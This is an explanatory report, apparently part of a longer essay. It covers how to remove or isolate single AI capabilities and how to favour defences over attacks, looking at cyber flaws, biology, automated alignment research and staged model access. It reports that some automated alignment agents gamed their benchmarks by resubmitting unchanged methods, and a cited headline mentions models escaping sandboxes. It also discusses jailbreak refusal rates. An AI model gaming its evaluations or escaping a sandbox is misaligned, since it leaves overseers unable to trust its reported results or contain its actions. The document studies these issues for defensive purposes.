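| Ordinary text | 44 | 42 |
| Difference | 16 | 8 |

Cyber ability rises by half a point for each extra point in coding ability. This ratio is like the spillover between two linked fields in Pichler and colleagues' model of patents. A ratio near zero would suggest that the two abilities had risen together because developers trained for both, while a ratio near one would mean that developers could hardly improve coding ability without improving cyber ability almost as much.

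Researchers would also have to train other copies on cyber tasks and measure how well they code, because the effect may be stronger in one direction. They would need to repeat the experiment with large models, since skills may carry over differently in small ones. They could also remove a skill, by filtering the training data or making the model unlearn it, and see which other skills get worse.

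## Advancing or removing a single AI capability

Several research groups have removed one subject from an AI model and checked what else changed. If the model keeps everything else, developers can hold that subject back while other capabilities advance. They can do this before training by choosing the data, during training by choosing which weights learn from which text, or after training by making the finished model worse at that subject. They can also build a narrow system with only one skill.

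### Leaving text out of the training data

Data filtering means removing text on a subject from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, so they searched every document for a list of technical terms. More than 90% of documents passed, and the strict filter dropped the rest. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents, which roughly halved the number removed from that stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

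On hazardous biology, the filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but still worse than an unfiltered model. Tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no clear loss. The effect of filtering on hazardous knowledge lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. The best safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long.

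Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points), with no significant drop in other subjects. Choosing a filter was also difficult, because the classifier that best recognised artificial examples of harmful text made the results slightly worse when the team added it to the filter for real documents.

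Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. A page about growing vegetables in water, for example, may contain one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and got slightly worse at biology, but showed no noticeable loss in more distant subjects.

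Filtering had more effect on larger models in these tests, but that trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives this worry some support. It studies low-quality rather than dangerous text, and finds that large models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

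Companies that train the largest models could answer this, but they publish little about their data. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, calls them "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). OpenAI has said, though, that it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of a model it released for download.

### Biological models without viruses

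Some AI models learn from gene or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein model, for example, learns to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence and can then help predict how a mutation will affect the protein. The developers of two such models left some viral data out of training as a precaution. Evo 2's training data exclude the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the training data for ESM3-open exclude many viral proteins.

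*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measures what such exclusions achieve by comparing pairs of models trained with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the correlation between their predictions about mutations in viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 with the filtered data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

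The exclusion therefore had a selective but uneven effect. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and predictions for some other families hardly changed. This may be partly because protein models don't represent viruses very well to begin with. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) finds that these models place viral proteins apart from cellular proteins, whether the training data contained no viral proteins or relatively few.

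The effect also did not last. Further training restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. That is less than 0.5% of the computation used to train the model, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longest test in *Deep Ignorance* also used less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is not the main obstacle, and argue that getting good data may be. The hazardous-knowledge questions and texts they used, a mild substitute for truly dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce. This argument is weaker for viral proteins, because biologists need public databases of them for medical research.

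### Confining a subject to part of the network

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the relevant text. Another approach keeps that text in the training data but controls where the model stores what it learns. Ordinarily, each example can change every weight in a network. The size and direction of each change depend on the weight's gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to make a network modular by blocking some of these gradients, so that text on a chosen subject changes only a chosen part of the network. Developers can delete that part after training.

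Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied a version of this method to a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology articles and set its weights to zero after training. This model was worse at biology than one trained without any biology articles, probably because articles on other subjects contain some biology too. It was also better at related subjects than a model trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. But reaching the same general performance took about 5% more computation than ordinary training.

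The method works even when many examples are unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part of the network, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. Once labelled examples have made part of the network specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that same part.

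Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations. For example, a hospital could use a version with virology but not nuclear physics. With filtering, every combination would need its own training run.

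Roland and colleagues measure how much of a subject a model retains by the amount of ordinary training needed to predict text about it equally well. When half of the training data had no labels, a model with its modules switched off matched one that had completed 60% of ordinary training, while the filtered model matched one at 85%. Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is knowledge of ordinary English, so 60% is a better result than it sounds.

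This also suggests why removal has more effect on larger models. A small model gets better at predicting virology papers mainly by learning English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model already has good English, so more of its improvement comes from learning facts about viruses, which it can't get from other text. Roland and colleagues offer this explanation for their results, in which removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with both filtering and modules. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes, and they have not tested how well the modules work after developers train the model to be a helpful assistant.

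### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on one subject while keeping its performance on others. One common method pushes the model's internal representation of text on that subject towards random values. Unlearning takes far less compute than training a new model, and developers can use it on a capability they discover only after training.

Unlearning has tended to hide knowledge rather than remove it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that the most comprehensive tests of unlearning's robustness reached this conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar view of safety training in general, as a "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has.

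Unlearned knowledge comes back with little further training, which is evidence that unlearning doesn't really erase it. If it did, the model should need about as much training to regain the knowledge as a model that had never seen it would need to learn it. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model that had unlearned biology regained it after 13 million tokens, while the models with strict filtering or a deleted part needed 92 million. At 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford found a thirteenfold difference between unlearning and their best filter, and the difference grew with model size.

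Unlearning probably works this way because training makes the smallest change that gives the desired answers. A model's knowledge of biology is spread over weights that also serve other subjects. Blocking the path from a question to its answer disturbs those subjects less than erasing the knowledge would. Consistent with this explanation, the survey reports that some models learn to treat words from the forbidden subject as a trigger for bad answers, so they also fail on harmless questions that contain those words.

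Hiding knowledge can still be useful. O'Brien and colleagues gave models biology questions and a passage that contained the answers. Models trained on filtered data did well because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking, a related method that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, stopped models from using the passage. Combining the two methods worked best overall, though enough further training can undo either one.

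### Building one capability by itself

A narrow system can advance one capability without adding others that would need to be removed. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot write a letter or a computer program. In an international blind test in 2020, its median error was about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold 2 has only about 93 million weights, and training it took roughly a hundredth of the computation used for GPT-3, a general language model from the same year that could not predict protein shapes.

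Narrow models can cost far less to train than general ones. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, training their largest protein model from scratch would cost about $19,000. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The two models do different jobs, so the comparison shows only that developing the protein model doesn't require paying for the general one.

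AlphaFold 2 also had two unusual advantages. Biologists had spent decades determining about 170,000 protein structures by experiment and had put them in a public database. Anyone could also check a prediction against a measured structure. Few protective technologies have both comparable data and such a clear measure of success. A funder who wants to speed one up may therefore need to pay for a good dataset rather than a better model.

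Making the training data narrower does not always help. Rathi and Radford used a pair of small models, with 122 million weights between them, to recognise medical text. The pair scored 0.830, where 1 is perfect, while a general model with 395 million weights scored 0.794. When they made half of the pair's training text medical, the score rose only to 0.834, and on a second test it fell slightly, so most of the pair's advantage must have come from other choices in how they built and trained it. Similarly, *ViroBench* (2026) finds that training on the genomes of many species helps a model capture patterns in viruses more than extra size does.

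Some people propose building such tools instead of general agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky distinguished AI that acts on its own from AI that works like a map service, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that many separate services, each with a limited task, could together do what people want from a general system. Critics reply that customers will prefer an agent, because someone has to choose the tools and connect their results. Barnett and colleagues' argument that assistance always needs a person applies equally here.

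A narrow system can also be dangerous, which is why developers left viruses out of the protein models. A narrow tool brings one capability forward without requiring a general model. However, it does not delay general models, and may make them more capable, since a general agent can use a good tool once it exists.

### Subjects and general skills

All the removal experiments concern subjects, or a language, rather than general skills.

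| Study | Method | Largest model (weights) | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology |
| Chen and colleagues | Filtering | Not published | Knowledge about weapons |
| Rathi and Radford | Filtering | 1.8 billion | Medicine |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering | 3 billion | Viral proteins |
| Shilov and colleagues | Reserved weights | 254 million | Biology, Spanish |
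| Roland and colleagues | Modules | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp |

Facts are relatively easy to separate because a model learns each one from a small share of documents, and few other tasks need it. Planning is harder to separate because recipes, court judgments, repair manuals and computer programs all contain examples of it. A filter that removed planning would have to remove much of the training data. Confining planning to a module would probably fail too, because the other subjects would need that module.

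O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data is also limited in preventing propensities such as toxicity. A model can be rude without knowing any particular fact, and in earlier experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour.

Many dangerous capabilities combine specific facts with general skills. Suppose an attack on a computer system has five steps, and a model completes each one 90% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If four steps need only general skills and filtering lowers the model's success on the fifth to 50%, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If the next model completes the four general steps 98% of the time, that rises to 46%, so general progress has cancelled about half of the filter's effect even though the filter works as well as before.

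Cybersecurity is a hard case, even though Roland and colleagues separated it about as well as the other subjects. They measured how well the model predicted research papers on security, not whether it could break into computer systems. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits largely to better coding and reasoning, which a module trained on security papers would not contain.

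None of these experiments removed programming or planning as a whole, so the claim that general skills can't be separated is plausible but untested. Roland and colleagues' work on Lisp comes closest. Their model lost much of its ability in Lisp but kept its ability in other programming languages, perhaps because languages differ in notation but draw on the same programming skill. To test the claim, researchers could put all computer code in one module, delete that module, and measure how far mathematics and planning decline. They would need a model large enough to be good at all three, and the largest in the table is far smaller than today's leading models.

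## Whether defences need the same AI capabilities as attacks

Even if developers can't remove a dangerous general skill from an AI model, people can choose which defences to build. Some defences depend on the same AI capability as the attack, so both become possible at about the same time. Others need no AI, and people could build them now. The table compares six defences with the threats they counter.

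| Defence | Threat | What both need | What only the defence needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software flaws | Intrusion | The ability to find flaws | Writing and installing patches |
| Vaccines | Engineered pathogens | Knowledge of how mutations change a virus | Trials, factories, distribution |
| Automated alignment research | Capable AI that acts against people's intentions | AI that can run experiments | Tests for bad behaviour |
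| Air disinfection | Airborne pathogens | Almost nothing | Lamps, filters, installation |
| Protective equipment | Pathogens | Almost nothing | Masks and stockpiles |
| Memory-safe programming languages | Intrusion | Almost nothing | New or rewritten code |

### Finding flaws for repair and intrusion

Defenders and attackers both first have to find a flaw in a program. A defender then confirms the flaw, writes a patch and gets users to install it, while an attacker writes an exploit and looks for machines without the patch. These later tasks overlap a little. Defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and attackers compare a program before and after a patch to learn where the flaw was.

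A better tool for finding flaws helps whoever uses it first, but defenders benefit only if they repair the flaws they find. Suppose a model finds 80 of a program's 100 flaws. If the defender repairs all 80, an attacker with the same model finds none of the other 20 if they are too hard for it, or about 16 if it missed them by chance. If the defender repairs only eight, the attacker finds more than 70 in either case.

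So far, repairs have lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, whose cyber ability came largely from general coding skill, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations and Anthropic found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

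Funders can therefore help defenders most by paying for the steps after discovery, which do little for attackers. Someone has to check each report, because when reviewers checked a sample of findings rated serious, 91% were real flaws but only 62% were serious. Maintainers also need time to write and test patches. Companies that repair their own code move faster. They patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model less skilled at cyber work than Mythos Preview.

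### Vaccines and pathogens

Vaccine designers need to know how mutations change a virus's proteins. For COVID-19, several designers changed two amino acids in the spike protein so that it would keep the shape that the best antibodies recognise. Similar knowledge might help someone make a virus that antibodies fail to recognise. Leaving viruses out of a protein model's training data, as some developers do, therefore makes the model less useful to both vaccine designers and attackers.

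But design can be a small part of the time it takes to make a vaccine. Moderna finalised the sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it in December. An AI model that halved the design time would have saved one day out of eleven months. Permanent clinical trial networks and spare factory capacity could save far more time, and neither helps anyone make a pathogen.

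This doesn't hold for every disease. Researchers have tried for decades to design an effective HIV vaccine, so for HIV the shared step is the slow one. People can also make it harder to complete steps that only the attacker needs, for example by having companies that sell custom DNA screen their orders.

### Automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Automating it requires AI agents that can read papers, propose training methods, write code and learn from failed experiments. Agents with those skills could also look for ways to make models more capable, so automating either kind of research depends on much the same technology. The main difference is what the agents try to improve.

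In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, saw the scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

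The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

c = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, gives c = 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. For shares of 0.8 and 0.2 on two benchmarks, the mean is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. If either share stays at zero, so does the mean, so an agent can't succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the rest. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

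The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. The human figure comes from a wider comparison in which 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one for each of the seven.

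The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Some of the reductions were also modest. In two of the runs on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

A smaller experiment may matter more for the order of progress. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score was 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. If this works in general, developers could use each model to align the next one, without waiting for a model as capable as the one being aligned. But the experiment covered only the ten failures, and the agent was optimising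 for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

These failures are all easy to measure, but others may not be. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that on tasks people can't easily check, agents' mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that a model is safe. Even with clear benchmarks, 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed involved cheating, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

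Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and in 48 hours an agent can run at most 96 half-hour experiments but only one that takes two days.

Making AI agents better at research would speed up work on capability as well as alignment. The best way to speed up alignment research separately is therefore to build tests. Before more capable agents exist, people can write benchmarks for failures that nobody measures yet and develop ways to catch agents that cheat.

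### Defences that need little or no AI

Cleaning the air works against a virus that nobody has seen before. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of virus settles at

E/(Vλ),

where E is the amount infected people breathe out per hour, V is the volume of the room and λ is the rate at which ventilation, filters, ultraviolet light and natural decay remove the virus. Raising λ from 3 to 12 an hour cuts the concentration by three quarters, whatever the virus.

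William and Mildred Wells put ultraviolet lamps in Philadelphia classrooms as early as 1937, and in a measles epidemic four years later far fewer children caught the disease in rooms with lamps. Later trials in other schools had weaker results, partly because children also infected one another elsewhere. Newer lamps use a wavelength that penetrates skin and eyes much less, so they can shine directly on occupied rooms. Better trial evidence and funding for installation would speed up adoption, and neither requires progress in AI.

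Reusable respirators, which are rubber masks with replaceable filters, have also existed for decades. A government could stockpile them for essential workers now. Someone handling a dangerous pathogen could wear one too, but they can already buy one.

Respirators and clean air also reinforce each other. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If cleaner air halves this to 1.5, and 60% of people take precautions that cut their own share of transmission by two thirds, the number falls to 1.5 × (0.4 + 0.6/3) = 0.9. The epidemic then shrinks, because each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, imagines an outbreak ending in roughly this way.

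Memory-safe languages prevent a class of software flaws. In an older language such as C, a faulty program may write data past the end of the memory set aside, and an attacker can use this to take control. A language such as Rust rejects most such errors before the program runs, or stops the program when one occurs. TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*, an article by a security vendor's technology chief, points out that many of the flaws described in Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview were of this kind. Google has reported that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages.

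Old code is harder to deal with because someone has to rewrite it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests using models like Mythos Preview to do this, which would make the defence depend on the same AI as the attack, though ordinary coding models may be good enough for much of the work. No programming language prevents stolen passwords or mistakes in a program's logic, so this defence can reduce the need for patches but not eliminate it.

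### Paying for defence without paying for the threat

Buterin's term d/acc stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Like Bostrom, he wants people to favour technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying, but he adds that they should work without a trusted authority in charge, because he thinks the authority can itself become the danger.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that AI may surpass people within a few years, before anyone can build enough defences. He partly accepts it, and would make people legally liable for harm their AI causes. He would also consider liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to encourage them to install patches. If liability weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could, for example,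 stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week.

Such a pause would hold back automated alignment research along with the threat, because both need the chips. It would help most where the defences need no AI, since people could keep installing air filters and rewriting software.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) look instead for uses of AI worth speeding up. They recommend tools that help people forecast and reason, tools that help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and tools against particular risks, such as early detection of outbreaks. They expect companies to build the most profitable tools soon anyway, so a funder may speed those up by only weeks or months, but could perhaps speed up tools that earn little by years.

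They suggest four ways to do it:

- collect training data and write tests for the task
- build software around existing models that improves their performance on it
- persuade companies and governments to give the tool more computing power
- remove other obstacles, such as a poor interface or users' lack of trust.

They leave out better learning algorithms, which are usually too general to advance one use in particular. They also prefer tests on which a model can improve without getting much better at other tasks.

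Critics object that money spent on defensive AI also funds general capability. This is a real concern when the defender buys access to a leading model, because the company selling it can spend the revenue on training its next model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that building tools far from AI research, such as negotiation software, probably has very little effect on the pace of AI progress. These tools may attract investment to AI, but they also draw skilled people away from other AI work. Tools that automate research could speed up AI more, and the paper treats this as a drawback to weigh against the benefit of having them sooner.

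Speeding up AI in general can do more harm than it seems, because it brings many threats forward. Suppose a project brings one defence forward by six months and AI in general by one month. That defence gains five months on its threat, but every other threat from AI arrives a month earlier. If more than five of those threats are as serious as the first and their defences don't speed up as well, the project does more harm than good. A small grant for a dataset is very unlikely to speed up AI by a month, but large contracts for leading models might.

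### Giving defenders access first

When attack and defence need the same AI capability, both become possible at the same time, but the company that develops it can still give defenders access first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. In June 2026 it announced that it would extend access beyond the original 50 organisations to about 150 more, including providers of power, water and health care. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

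OpenAI restricted access to some of GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions rather than to the whole model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rates Astra as the company's first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A small group of testers, including the US government, got the full cyber functions first, and other approved defenders were to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

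This arrangement depends on the model refusing everyone else. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, someone making five independent attempts would have a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915⁵). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts, so this figure doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards also hinder legitimate defenders.

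OpenAI has tried to separate repair from attack in its access rules. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes one access tier, Daybreak Blue, as suited to finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches. Another tier, Daybreak Red, gives vetted specialists a model trained for work such as writing exploits. That model completed 95% of advanced requests in OpenAI's test, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% even with Blue access. The rules can't fully separate repair from attack, because Blue users still get help finding flaws, which attackers and defenders both need to do.

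Both companies decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of central control that d/acc is meant to avoid. They also exclude most defenders at first. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need such tools, about a thousand times as many as had joined its programme by June.

### How long the lead lasts

Staged access stops working once anyone can download a comparable model, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole networks.

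With the same lag, a downloadable model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model on cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. The leading models keep improving, so that result doesn't show how far Kimi K3 was behind Mythos Preview. The lead could end sooner if someone stole a closed model or a rival company released one with weak safeguards.

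Defenders who always get the newest model first could keep a lead indefinitely. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). But every such model finds new flaws, which defenders have to repair before downloadable models can find them too.

Normal practice leaves little time for that. Researchers usually publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if one is ready within the 90 days. If the patch is ready on day 89, users have until about day 134 to install it, nearly four and a half months after discovery. That fits within a lead of seven months but not one of four. Patches for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks on average, but that average was calculated in May and could include only flaws that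 maintainers had patched by then.

Most of the flaws Anthropic has found in open-source software have not been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by Anthropic up to November, of which Anthropic's public record marks 217 as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes date from after early September. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its count probably understates the fixes, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Many findings also need no fix. The maintainers of curl, for example, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Still, even ten times as many fixes would cover less than 6% of the findings.

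The lead has been long enough for some defenders. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and it can send updates straight to its users. Volunteers who maintain a small software library can't send fixes directly to everyone who relies on it, because other companies first have to add the repaired library to their own products. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) quotes the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, as warning that current patch cycles "were not built for this environment".

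Defenders can make a flaw harder to exploit even when a patch will come too late. Anthropic recommends stricter default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs of network activity. None of these requires a leading AI model, and they can protect a system whose flaws nobody has found yet.
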